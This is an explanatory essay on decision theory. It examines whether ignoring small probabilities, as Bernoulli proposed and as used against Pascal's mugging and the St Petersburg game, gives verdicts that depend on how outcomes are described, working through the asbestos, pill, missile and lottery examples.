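# Ignoring small probabilities: how cutoffs depend on the way outcomes are described, and whether naive, state or tail discounting avoids it

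## Prospects, outcomes and the case for ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting is the view that people choosing between risky options should treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714, in a letter about a gambling puzzle, and the philosopher Bradley Monton later named it "Nicolausian discounting", according to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Discounting is a way to avoid the standard theory of rational choice's conclusion that a large enough prize can justify almost any sacrifice, however small the chance of winning.

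The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that describing a possibility in more detail can make it less probable. For example, rain tomorrow is more likely than rain tomorrow that starts between 3:10 and 3:11. If a cutoff applies to each item on a list of possibilities, the advice may depend on how the list describes them.

### Two ways to divide one bet

A bet on one roll of a fair die pays 30 if the die shows a six, 6 if it shows a four or a five, and 0 otherwise. The bet is a *prospect*, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An *outcome* is one way the prospect may turn out. The payoffs here are *utilities*, numbers for how good each outcome is for the person choosing. Described by its outcomes, the bet gives 30 with probability 1/6, 6 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 1/2.

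One can also describe the bet by *states*. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, that together with the chosen option determines the outcome. Here, each way the die can land is a state.

| Face of the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Utility of the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Both lists are *partitions*, meaning divisions of all the possibilities into parts that exclude one another and leave nothing out. The list of outcomes is coarser, since it puts the four and the five in one part and the three losing faces in another. A still finer list could split the six according to whether the die stops on the left or the right half of the table.

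For the standard theory the choice of list makes no difference. As Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford thesis on the subject, sets it out, the *expected utility* of a prospect X is

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o in that prospect and u(o) is its utility. By outcomes, the die bet comes to 30 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/2 = 7. By states it comes to (0 + 0 + 0 + 6 + 6 + 30)/6, which is also 7. The agreement is no accident. If someone splits an outcome of probability p and utility u into two pieces with probabilities q and p − q, the term pu turns into qu + (p − q)u, and that is pu again. Expected utility is in this sense *description-invariant*: it gives the same verdict however one splits or groups the possibilities, as long as the pieces keep their utilities.

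Expected utility theory is the claim that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Kosonen reviews two arguments for it. The first is that over many trials of the same gamble, the average gain will very probably be close to the expected utility. The second is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a person chooses as if maximizing expected utility if they can compare any two prospects, rank them transitively, do not change the ranking when both are mixed in the same way with a third, and never treat one prospect as infinitely better than another.

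The first argument is weaker than it looks, because long-run reasoning can count against maximizing expected utility. If a gamble pays off so rarely that even a lifetime of accepting it will almost certainly bring nothing, then refusing it will almost certainly do best.

### What goes wrong when utilities have no ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a short proof that if utilities have no upper limit, the theory ranks some long shots above sure things, however small the probability of winning. Let u be the utility of any good thing a person could have for certain, and p any probability above zero. Because utilities have no upper limit, some payoff is worth more than u/p. A chance p of that payoff has an expected utility above u, so the theory ranks it above the sure thing. For example, if each happy year counts as much as the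 last, a one-in-a-trillion chance of slightly more than 100 trillion happy years beats 100 happy years for sure. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this property *reckless*.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day or one unit of utility to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 1,000/10 = 100 units, less the one unit in the wallet. Because Pascal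 is committed to maximizing expected utility, he hands over the wallet. If he had thought the mugger a million times less likely to deliver, the mugger could have kept the expected gain the same by promising a million times as many days.

The St Petersburg game needs no magician. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and if that happens on toss n the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of stopping at toss n is (1/2)ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds the same amount to the expectation:

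(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A maximizer should thus give up any finite amount to play once, even though the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 units and only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than 1,000. Because every prize is finite, the maximizer also ranks the ticket above every prize it could win. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this further oddity from James Joyce.

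### Bernoulli's proposal

Nicolaus Bernoulli invented the St. Petersburg game in 1713, at first with a die. Richard Pulskamp translated the letters in which Bernoulli and his correspondents argued over it into English as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In February 1714, Bernoulli told the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that a fair price is not always the mathematical expectation, because cases of very small probability must be "neglected and counted for nulls", however much they would pay. For the same reason, he thought that a ticket in a lottery with very many tickets and only one or two great prizes is worth less than an equal share of the prize money.

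Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, offered a rival explanation in 1728. He wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that sums beyond some point are all the same to them. With a cap at 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million), and with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half those in the version above, he got a value of 13 coins. Bernoulli thought instead that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard losing as morally certain, not because huge fortunes are all equally pleasant. Later literature gives him some support on this point, since paying the prizes directly in utility, as in the version above, restores the paradox, and then only an upper limit on utility itself would help.

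Bernoulli was less sure how to apply his own idea. Suppose a sensible person will not pay 20 coins because a prize above 20 seems impossible. Bernoulli first added up the chances of all the prizes from 32 coins upward, 1/64 + 1/128 + …, and got 1/32. He took that as the largest probability that counts for nothing. The prize of 16 has a chance of exactly 1/32, so it drops out as well, and the four prizes left contribute half a coin each, which makes the game worth 2 coins. Then he tried taking the prizes one at a time. Each prize from 32 upward has a chance below 1/32, so only chances *below* 1/32 need count for nothing, and the prize of 16 should stay in and add another half coin. (The 1728 letter still has 2 coins as the answer to this second calculation. In a letter of 1732 he gave 2½.)

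He also saw that there is no obvious place to set an exact limit. He wrote that there is no more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much wealth he could use, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

### Modern defenders: permitted or required

People often ignore small risks in everyday decisions, as Martin Smith (2022) observes, but expected utility theory does not allow for this. Two philosophers have tried to accommodate the practice, one making a stronger claim than the other.

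Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that ignoring very improbable outcomes is rationally *permitted*. His principle is that for any gamble in any decision, there is some positive probability such that the agent need not consider outcomes less probable than that. Everyone agrees that one may ignore outcomes of probability zero, but no norm that people have to apply can demand infinite precision, so in practice this norm must also cover probabilities slightly above zero. The threshold may differ from one gamble to the next. It needs to, because a single threshold for everything would let someone ignore half a million one-in-a-million dangers, and if those are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 39 percent.

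Nicholas Smith's standard permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it, so it only partly resolves the original puzzle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who chooses *not* to ignore them, and pays a fortune to play the St Petersburg game, is not irrational by that standard.

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, closes that gap by requiring people to discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever utilities are attached to them. Monton argues that people who don't do this will, in cases like the mugging, with high probability end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Each person sets their own threshold, and Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below that, so on Monton's view Pascal should keep his wallet even if the mugger promises more.

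That firmness has a drawback, which a story from Beckstead and Thomas illustrates. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1 percent. Every swap looks worth making, yet after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10²¹. Someone with Monton's threshold avoids this outcome by refusing a swap at around number 35,200, where the probability falls below 1 in 2 quadrillion. But that person must refuse it however many years the devil adds, even though it cuts the probability by the same 0.1 percent as the swap before. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timidity*, and they prove that any theory with transitive rankings is either timid or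 reckless. So timidity alone can't be a decisive objection to discounting, since a reckless theory can lead someone to accept all 50,000 swaps.

### Two tests for any rule

Anyone who gives up expected utility theory still needs a way to tell sensible decision rules from bad ones. They can rely mostly on two principles, both much harder to doubt than the theory itself.

Under *statewise dominance*, a prospect X is better than a prospect Y if X is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. For example, X could be the die bet from before, and Y the same bet with a smaller top prize.

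| | Faces 1–3 | Faces 4–5 | Face 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 12 |

X is at least as good as Y whatever the die shows, and better if it shows a six. Kosonen quotes Jeffrey Russell on giving up this reason for preferring X: "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right."

*Stochastic dominance* depends only on how likely each payoff is, not on which state brings it. If X gives at least as high a chance as Z of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance for some level, X is better. Let Z pay 12 on a one, 6 on a two or a three, and nothing on the other faces. Statewise dominance does not rank X and Z, because Z does better whenever the die shows three or less, but X is still better by stochastic dominance.

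| | At least 6 | At least 12 | At least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Z | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance when the state in which X does better has a positive probability. Kosonen shows that if the state is possible but has probability zero, even expected utility theory can fail to rank X above Y. Discounting can conflict with both principles because X beats Y only on the six, and a rule that ignores the six may rank them as equally good.

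### Small probabilities of what?

Kosonen puts this question to everyone who wants to discount small probabilities, and the die bet shows why it needs an answer. Suppose the threshold is 1/5, which is absurdly high but convenient. Applied to outcomes, it removes the prize of 30, which has probability 1/6, and keeps the prize of 6, which has probability 1/3. Applied to states, it removes every face, including the two that bring the prize of 6, because each has a probability of only 1/6.

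Applying the threshold to outcomes does not remove the problem. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results. One loses a dollar, one pays nothing, and the other 998 pay something, for an average gain of $498.50. Anyone should want to play, but with a threshold of 1/500 every result is too improbable to count, even though no two results pay the same and nobody has split an outcome artificially.

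One could instead apply the threshold to a range of results, such as "at least 100 dollars", which has a probability of about 0.9 in Pruss's game. Bernoulli tried both approaches in 1728, first adding up the chances of all the prizes from 32 coins upward and then considering each prize separately.

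## How splitting an outcome changes the verdict

The simplest way to ignore small probabilities is to apply the threshold to each outcome separately, as Bernoulli did when he took the prizes one at a time. Kosonen calls this *naive discounting*. For each option, the agent goes through four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. Drop every outcome with a probability below the threshold t.
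3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Work out the expected utility with these new probabilities.

The best option is the one with the highest result. As a formula, the value of a prospect X is

ND(X) = [Σ p(o) · u(o)] / [Σ p(o)],

where both sums run only over outcomes with p(o) ≥ t. In the die bet, a threshold of 1/5 removes the prize of 30. That leaves 6 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 1/2. These add up to 5/6, so they become 2/5 and 3/5, and the bet is worth 6 × 2/5 = 2.4 instead of 7.

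Bernoulli skipped the third step, rescaling the remaining probabilities. Without it, the die bet would be worth 2, as if the six paid nothing. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility changes nobody's preferences, yet the missing six would then count as 100 units worse than losing the bet. Rescaling avoids this by giving the probabilities the agent would have after learning that none of the dropped outcomes will happen.

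### The asbestos case

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith imagines a householder who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. Of the houses built nearby at about the same time, 1 in 10,000 has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. The threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000.

To put numbers on the stakes, let a safely hung painting be worth 1, releasing asbestos −20,000, and leaving the wall alone 0. If the householder lists asbestos as one outcome, its probability is above the threshold. The rule drops nothing, and drilling is worth

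0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000 = −1.0001.

That is worse than leaving the wall alone, so the rule forbids drilling. If the householder lists the two kinds separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the rule drops both. That leaves only the safe outcome, whose probability rises from 0.9999 to 1. Drilling is then worth 1, so the rule permits it, even though nothing about the wall has changed.

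Kosonen calls this the *outcome individuation problem*. Martin Smith calls it the *disjunction problem*, because "blue or brown" is more probable than either colour alone. Someone who ignores blue asbestos and brown asbestos separately has in effect ignored asbestos, which is too probable to ignore.

A lower threshold only means that the outcome has to be split into more parts. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, and the two lists still give opposite verdicts under it. With Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, the householder would have to distinguish 15 equally likely kinds of asbestos release instead of two. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the householder would need more than 200 billion kinds, which could easily be distinguished by the exact positions of the fibres.

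Splitting an outcome can make the rule ignore a large danger in the same way. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers an agent who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has a 0.8 probability of catching the disease. If that risk is the same at every moment of the hour, the probability of catching it in any given quarter of a second is 1 in 18,000. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the rule drops all 14,400 of these outcomes. It keeps only the outcome in which the agent stays healthy, and raises its probability from 0.2 to 1. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the general point that however risky an act is, dividing the bad result finely enough puts every part below the threshold.

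### Why expected utility does not change

The die bet's expected utility stayed the same under splits into parts of equal utility. The parts may also differ in utility, as long as the utility of the whole is their average, weighted by probability. Suppose an outcome o has probability p and consists of parts with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and utilities u₁, …, uₙ. The condition is

u(o) = (p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ)/p.

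Multiplying both sides by p gives p · u(o) = p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ. The left side is what the whole outcome adds to the expected utility, and the right side is what its parts add together. Splitting the outcome changes no other term, so the expected utility stays the same.

For example, if blue asbestos were worth −30,000 and brown −10,000, "asbestos" would be worth their average, −20,000. The two outcomes lower the value of drilling by 2 in total whether they are listed separately (1.5 and 0.5) or together. Giving "asbestos" any other utility would change the decision problem, not just its description.

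Even when a modeller respects this condition, naive discounting can give different verdicts on the same choice, and grouping outcomes can change the verdict as much as splitting them. In Bostrom's mugging, Pascal keeps his wallet under Monton's threshold if he lists the mugger's reward as a separate outcome. But he could instead list a single outcome, "I hand over the wallet", with probability 1 and the averaged utility of 99. The rule then doesn't discard that outcome, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A defender of discounting will reasonably object that this outcome lumps together results that Pascal values very differently, but the objection relies on a principle about which outcomes belong together, and the four steps don't include one.

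### Why no cutoff on separate outcomes can match this

One might hope that a cleverer cutoff would solve the problem. Suppose a rule gives each outcome a weight w(p) that depends only on that outcome's own probability p, and values a prospect at

Σ w(p(o)) · u(o).

Under expected utility, w(p) = p. Under a cutoff at t without rescaling, w(p) = p if p ≥ t, and w(p) = 0 if p < t.

Now take an outcome with probability p + q and a utility u other than zero, and split it into two parts with probabilities p and q and the same utility. Before the split it adds w(p + q) · u to the value of the prospect. Afterwards the parts add w(p) · u + w(q) · u. These are equal only if

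w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q).

A cutoff violates this equation. In the asbestos case, p and q are both 1/20,000, so the left side is 1/10,000 and the right side is 0.

A gentler function doesn't help either. Suppose w satisfies the equation, is never negative, and gives weight 0 to some positive probability p. Every probability smaller than p must then also have weight 0, because the weights of the parts of p add up to 0 and none is negative. But a probability of 1 can be split into finitely many parts no larger than p, so it has weight 0 too. A rule of this kind that ignores any positive probability must therefore ignore certainties. If certainty has weight 1 instead, each of n equal parts must have weight 1/n. Since w is never negative, it follows that w(p) = p for every probability, which is expected utility again.

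Naive discounting also rescales, so an outcome's final weight depends partly on what else is on the list. This does not rescue it. Let s be the total weight of the other outcomes and m their average utility. Before the split, the rescaled value of the prospect is

[w(p + q) · u + s · m] / [w(p + q) + s].

This is a weighted average of u and m. If s is positive and u differs from m, the average changes whenever the weight on u changes, so it stays fixed only if w(p) + w(q) again equals w(p + q). Rescaling multiplies all the surviving weights by the same factor and leaves zero weights at zero.

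The argument applies only to rules that discount each outcome according to its own probability alone. Tail discounting, which removes the best and worst ends of a prospect, avoids it because whether it removes an outcome depends on that outcome's rank among the others.

### When nothing is left

If a modeller splits everything finely enough, naive discounting stops giving any verdict. In another of Martin Smith's examples, an agent can relieve a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of 10 million. Ten of the pills are poisonous, the rest are painkillers, and all of them look alike. The threshold is 1 in 5 million. (In the paper, the probabilities and the threshold are each a tenth of the figures used here, because 1 in 10 million appears with one zero too many. The argument is the same.)

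The rule keeps the poison pills if they are listed as a single outcome, with a probability of 1 in a million, and drops them all if they are listed separately, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. But someone who lists the poison pills separately has no obvious reason to group the painkillers together. If every pill is listed separately, there are 10 million outcomes, and the rule drops all of them.

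Both sums in the formula are then zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Under the rule, the agent has to suppose that they hand over a pill but that it is none of the pills in the pile, which is impossible. The pill's value is therefore undefined rather than zero, so the agent has no number to compare with the headache and gets no advice.

Martin Smith states the general result that any list of an option's outcomes can be divided finely enough for every outcome to fall below the threshold. This holds as long as every possibility with a positive probability contains a less probable one that also has a positive probability. For example, if the householder's list also records 14 tosses of a fair coin in another house, each outcome splits into 16,384 equally likely versions. Even if an outcome is certain, each of its versions then has a probability below 1 in 15,000. For Monton's threshold, 51 tosses would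 be enough.

The natural reply, that outcomes shouldn't be distinguished by irrelevant details such as coin tosses in another house, doesn't help with Pruss's game. The game gives a random whole-dollar prize from −1 to N, so its outcomes differ only in money. Each of the N + 2 equally likely prizes has probability 1/(N + 2). Once N is greater than 1/t − 2, that probability is below the cutoff t, and every prize is ignored.

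Pruss also considers a more charitable reading, on which the agent drops improbable outcomes only until their *total* probability reaches t. This reading doesn't specify which outcomes to drop first. With N = 998 and a threshold of 1/500, the agent may drop two of the 1,000 prizes. The game is worth $499.50 if the agent drops the two lowest and $497.50 if it drops the two highest. The $2 difference hardly matters here, but if the top prize were astronomically large, whether the agent should play could depend on which outcomes it drops first.

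A discounter could also lower the threshold whenever it would exclude every outcome. With a threshold of 1/1,000, every prize in this game counts again, and the rule agrees with expected utility. Kosonen points out that this cannot work when every outcome has a probability of exactly zero. For example, an ideally sharp dart is certain to land somewhere on a board, but its probability of hitting any particular point is zero. If each point brings a different utility, any positive threshold excludes every outcome. Kosonen adds that a discounter might dismiss such cases as rare in practice.

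They are not so exotic, since time, distance and dosage are usually modelled as continuous. Beckstead and Thomas take the prospect of living x more happy years, where x is any real number between 0 and 1, chosen at random. Expected utility theory replaces the sum with an integral. If utility is proportional to time, the prospect is worth

∫₀¹ x dx = 1/2,

or half a happy year. Under naive discounting, it has no value at all.

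Rounding the lifespans restores an answer, but the answer depends on the unit. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the modeller rounds to the hour, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 8,760. That is above the 1 in 15,000 cutoff used for the asbestos, so the rule keeps every outcome and the prospect is worth half a year. If the modeller rounds to the minute, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 525,600, and the rule drops them all.

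### Splitting only the losses or only the gains

A modeller can get a particular verdict by splitting only some of the outcomes. In the asbestos case, the modeller could list drilling safely as 15,000 equally likely outcomes that differ in how the plaster dust settles, each with a probability just below 1 in 15,000. If the asbestos outcome is left unsplit, it is the only one the rule keeps, and its probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.

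The table gives the value of drilling under each description, for the original harm and for a milder one. Leaving the wall alone is always worth 0.

| What the modeller splits | Asbestos worth −20,000 | Asbestos worth −5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0001 | 0.4999 |
| Only the asbestos outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Only the safe outcome | −20,000 | −5,000 |
| Both | no value | no value |

The top row also gives the expected utility, which counts against drilling if the harm is −20,000 and in favour of it if the harm is −5,000. In both cases, the rule permits drilling if the losses are split and forbids it if the gains are split.

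Beckstead and Thomas split the gains in an offer that has no downside. The devil offers ten years of happy life with probability 1/2, and nothing otherwise. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, the rule recommends accepting. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If these are listed as separate outcomes, the rule ignores them all, treats "nothing" as certain, and ranks accepting and refusing equally. Beckstead and Thomas consider that verdict plainly wrong.

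Banning artificial splits would not end all these cases, because in some, such as an example from Barrington, the split is a fact about the world. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, can each test a missile that has a probability of 0.004 of malfunctioning and killing civilians. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, which Barrington models as an infinite loss, and both ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. Doris's will hit one of two buildings, equally likely, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other, so the average number of deaths is the same. Boris has one bad outcome with probability 0.004, which is above the threshold, so he is not allowed to test his missile. Doris is allowed to test hers, because she has two bad outcomes with probability 0.002 each, and both fall below the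 threshold.

A third commander, Morris, has a slightly safer missile. It malfunctions with probability 0.0029, so the rule ignores the malfunction and lets him fire. Then someone offers him a bonus: if the test succeeds, he will also receive one of 400 different prizes, chosen at random. Each successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.0025, so the rule ignores every outcome. Lowering the threshold to 0.0024 brings back the prizes, but it also brings back the malfunction. The rule then no longer lets Morris fire, even though the bonus only improves his prospects.

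The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach proposed a threshold that varies with the probabilities of the outcomes. According to Martin Smith, it ignores an outcome only if that outcome is improbable relative to the most probable one. The rule never ignores the most probable outcome, so it always gives some answer. But splitting an outcome can still change the verdict. In Barrington's example, the relative threshold is 0.003, a safe result has a probability of 0.998, and a violation of duty has a probability of 0.002. The ratio of the violation's probability to the safe result's is about 0.002, so the rule ignores the violation. If the safe result is split into two outcomes with a probability of 0.499 each, the ratio doubles to about 0.004, and the violation counts.

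Martin Smith shows that a modeller can make any outcome with a positive probability the only one that counts, by leaving it whole and dividing all the others until each is negligible by comparison. Under a relative threshold of 0.003, someone who divided every other possibility in Pascal's mugging into about 3.4 quintillion equal pieces could treat the mugger's promise as certain.

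## Attempts to fix one correct division of outcomes

A defender of discounting can admit that different lists of outcomes lead to different verdicts but insist that only one list is correct. On this view, the householder who drills because blue and brown asbestos are listed separately has made a modelling mistake, and the rule is not at fault. The defender then needs a principle that picks out the correct list before anyone applies the threshold.

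### The most detailed list

One candidate is the most detailed division. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a "grand world" model that includes everything that might be relevant to a decision. Martin Smith cites James Joyce and Johanna Thoma in support of the idea that when a fine model and a coarse one disagree, people should follow the fine one because it contains more information.

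This is good advice for an expected utility maximizer. Someone who lumps two kinds of dust together has to estimate their average harm, and can check that estimate by listing them separately. Once the estimate is right, both lists give the same expected utility, so extra detail can only help. Under naive discounting, however, extra detail can lead to worse decisions, because each split may push an outcome's probability below the threshold.

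In the asbestos case, the rule advises against drilling if the list has one colour and in favour of it if the list has two. Choosing the finer list therefore seems at first to favour drilling. But the drill could also release plaster, wood or concrete, and a thorough modeller could record the exact quantity and chemical composition of each. Martin Smith points out that this produces millions of outcomes, all below the threshold, so the rule gives no verdict.

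There may be no finest list of outcomes, since the modeller can always divide them further by recording one more coin toss in another house. But Savage's grand world only has to include what might be *relevant*, so perhaps the modeller should stop dividing outcomes once the differences no longer matter to anyone.

### Splitting only where there is a preference

Under what Kosonen calls *individuation by preference*, two outcomes are different if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. The agent adds up the probabilities of all possibilities with the same utility and compares each total with the threshold. If someone is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, those count as one outcome. The rule can then keep that outcome even if the probabilities of the dollar and the apple are each below the threshold.

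This principle resolves many of the awkward cases. Blue and brown asbestos are equally harmful, so they count as one outcome, and the householder leaves the wall alone. Coin tosses in another house make no difference. Pascal can't list "I hand over the wallet" as a single outcome, because he is far from indifferent about what happens next. The principle makes naive discounting description-invariant in one respect, because splitting or grouping *equally good* possibilities never changes the result when they all count as one outcome.

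The problem is that even the slightest preference between two outcomes separates them. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a prospect gives a 0.5 chance of exactly 100, and otherwise nothing. If the prize is instead drawn at random from 100.01, 100.02, and so on up to 101, there are 100 possible prizes, each with probability 0.005, and the agent prefers the larger ones to the smaller ones.

| Prospect | Expected utility | Naive discounting, t = 0.01 |
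|---|---|---|
| 0.5 chance of exactly 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 chance of a prize from 100.01 to 101 | 50.25 | 0 |

The rule drops all 100 prizes and keeps only the outcome of winning nothing. An agent would therefore give up a guaranteed 10 for the first prospect but not for the second, even though the second pays more whenever it pays.

Losses behave the same way. If blue asbestos were worth −20,001 instead of −20,000, the two colours would become separate outcomes again and the rule would permit drilling, even though the danger is slightly worse. Martin Smith gives a starker example using the pile of 10 million pills, ten of which are poisonous. If each poison pill would kill one person, the ten form a single outcome, which the rule keeps, and the agent may not hand over a pill. Now suppose that the first poison pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to the tenth, which would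 kill ten. These are ten different outcomes, and the rule drops each of them, so the agent may hand over a pill even though the expected number of deaths has risen from 1 in a million to 5.5 in a million.

A privileged list of outcomes would not help with Boris and Doris, the two commanders in Barrington's example, because each commander's list already suits their own decision.

Kosonen contrasts individuation by preference with *individuation by justifiers*, a principle that the philosopher John Broome put forward in 1991. Under Broome's principle, two outcomes are distinct exactly when some difference between them would justify a rational person in preferring one to the other, so whims don't affect how outcomes are divided. A householder who prefers brown dust to blue just because of the colour has two outcomes under individuation by preference, but presumably only one under Broome's principle.

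Broome's principle can also produce a finer list of outcomes than the agent's preferences would. Suppose that a dollar and an apple each have a probability of 0.006, and the threshold is 0.01. If the agent is indifferent between them, her preferences group them as one outcome with probability 0.012, which the rule keeps. But if it would be rational to prefer one of them, Broome's principle separates them, and the rule drops both. The principle doesn't help with the prizes or the pills either, because it is rational to prefer 101 to 100 and one death to two.

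### Moving the threshold

A discounter could adjust the threshold to suit the list of outcomes instead of changing the list. Lowering the threshold until some outcome is above it would still leave the 100 prizes ignored, because winning nothing has a probability of 0.5 and is already above the threshold.

If the losing half of the prospect also varies, the adjustment does happen, but where it stops depends on small details. Suppose the loser receives a consolation payment between 0 and 1. With 80 equally likely payments, each has a probability of 0.00625, compared with 0.005 for each prize. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 therefore includes the payments first, and the prospect is worth less than 1. With 125 payments, each has a probability of 0.004, so the prizes are included first and the prospect is worth about 100.5. If the payments average 0.5, the expected utility is about 50.5 in both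 cases.

Barrington shows what can go wrong when the threshold depends on which options are available. A clinician has an absolute duty not to kill patients and can give a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of being deadly. Mixing in a chemical turns the vaccine pink and raises that chance to 1 in a million. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the rule ignores both risks and treats the two vaccines as equally good, although the pink one is a hundred times deadlier. The discounter can correct this by lowering the threshold to 1 in 50 million, so that the rule ranks the original vaccine first, no vaccine second and the pink vaccine last.

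Then a blue vaccine arrives, with a risk of 1 in a billion. To rank it above the original, the discounter has to move the threshold again, to somewhere between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million. Now the original vaccine also counts as a risk of violating the duty, so the rule ranks it below giving no vaccine. The clinician used to prefer the original vaccine to none, and that preference has reversed only because a third vaccine became available.

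### A threshold relative to the other outcomes

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends moral theories on which some considerations, such as a person's life, take priority over lesser ones at any cost. Critics object that such theories can't cope with risk, since almost any act carries some small chance of killing someone. Lee-Stronach's relative threshold lets an agent set such chances aside. If r is the threshold and o* is the most probable outcome of the act, the agent ignores an outcome o when

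p(o) / p(o*) < r.

Splitting only some of the outcomes can change this rule's verdict. Martin Smith observes that if we split everything evenly to avoid this, the threshold has no effect. When all the outcomes are about equally probable, none is improbable relative to another, so the rule ignores nothing and agrees with expected utility.

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, one of which pays 10 million units, and the relative threshold is 0.003. If the agent lists the outcomes as "win" and "lose", winning is about a million times less likely than losing, so the rule ignores it and a ticket is worth nothing. If the agent lists the outcomes by the number on the winning ticket, there are a million equally likely outcomes, so the rule keeps them all and a ticket is worth its expected utility of 10 units. The agent would then pay 9 units for a ticket that will almost certainly lose.

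Individuation by preference would rule out the second list, because all the losing results are equally good. But the organizers could restore that list by giving every losing ticket a slightly different consolation prize, none worth more than a thousandth of a unit. There would then be a million equally likely outcomes, and the jackpot would count in full. A discounter who refused to pay 9 units for the original ticket would now pay that much for a practically identical one.

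Martin Smith also objects to the way Lee-Stronach applies the threshold. Lee-Stronach suggests leaving negligible outcomes out of the model, whereas Smith would keep them in the model and have the decision rule ignore them. This matters when new evidence arrives. Smith gives an act with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.001, the third is negligible. If the agent then learns that the first outcome will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, well above the threshold. An agent who has deleted the third outcome cannot restore it. So even a discounter who had found the right list of outcomes for one decision would need to keep the full list for later decisions.

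### Merging neighbouring outcomes

The rule ignores the 100 prizes near 100 because it treats prizes such as 100.01 and 100.02 as unrelated. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes that the agent merge improbable outcomes until each merged outcome reaches the threshold, give it the average utility of its parts, and then discount. Merging the 100 prizes in neighbouring pairs gives 50 outcomes with probability 0.01 each. The rule keeps them all, so the prospect has its full value of 50.25 again.

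The essay also shows how simple merging can go wrong. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and the agent can swap a sure payoff of 1 unit for either of two prospects, C and D.

| | With probability 1 in 1.5 million | With another 1 in 1.5 million | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 million | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10 million | 9 million | 0 |

In each prospect, the two positive payoffs are too improbable to count separately, but together they have a probability of about 1.33 in a million. Merging them gives an average payoff of about 5 million for C and 9.5 million for D. This makes C worth about 6.7 units and D about 12.7, so both beat the sure unit. For D, this seems reasonable to someone who takes a chance of 1.33 in a million seriously, because D offers that chance of a huge payoff. In C, the chance of a huge payoff is only 1 in 1.5 million, which the agent has decided to ignore. It counts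 only because C also offers a similar chance of winning 1 unit.

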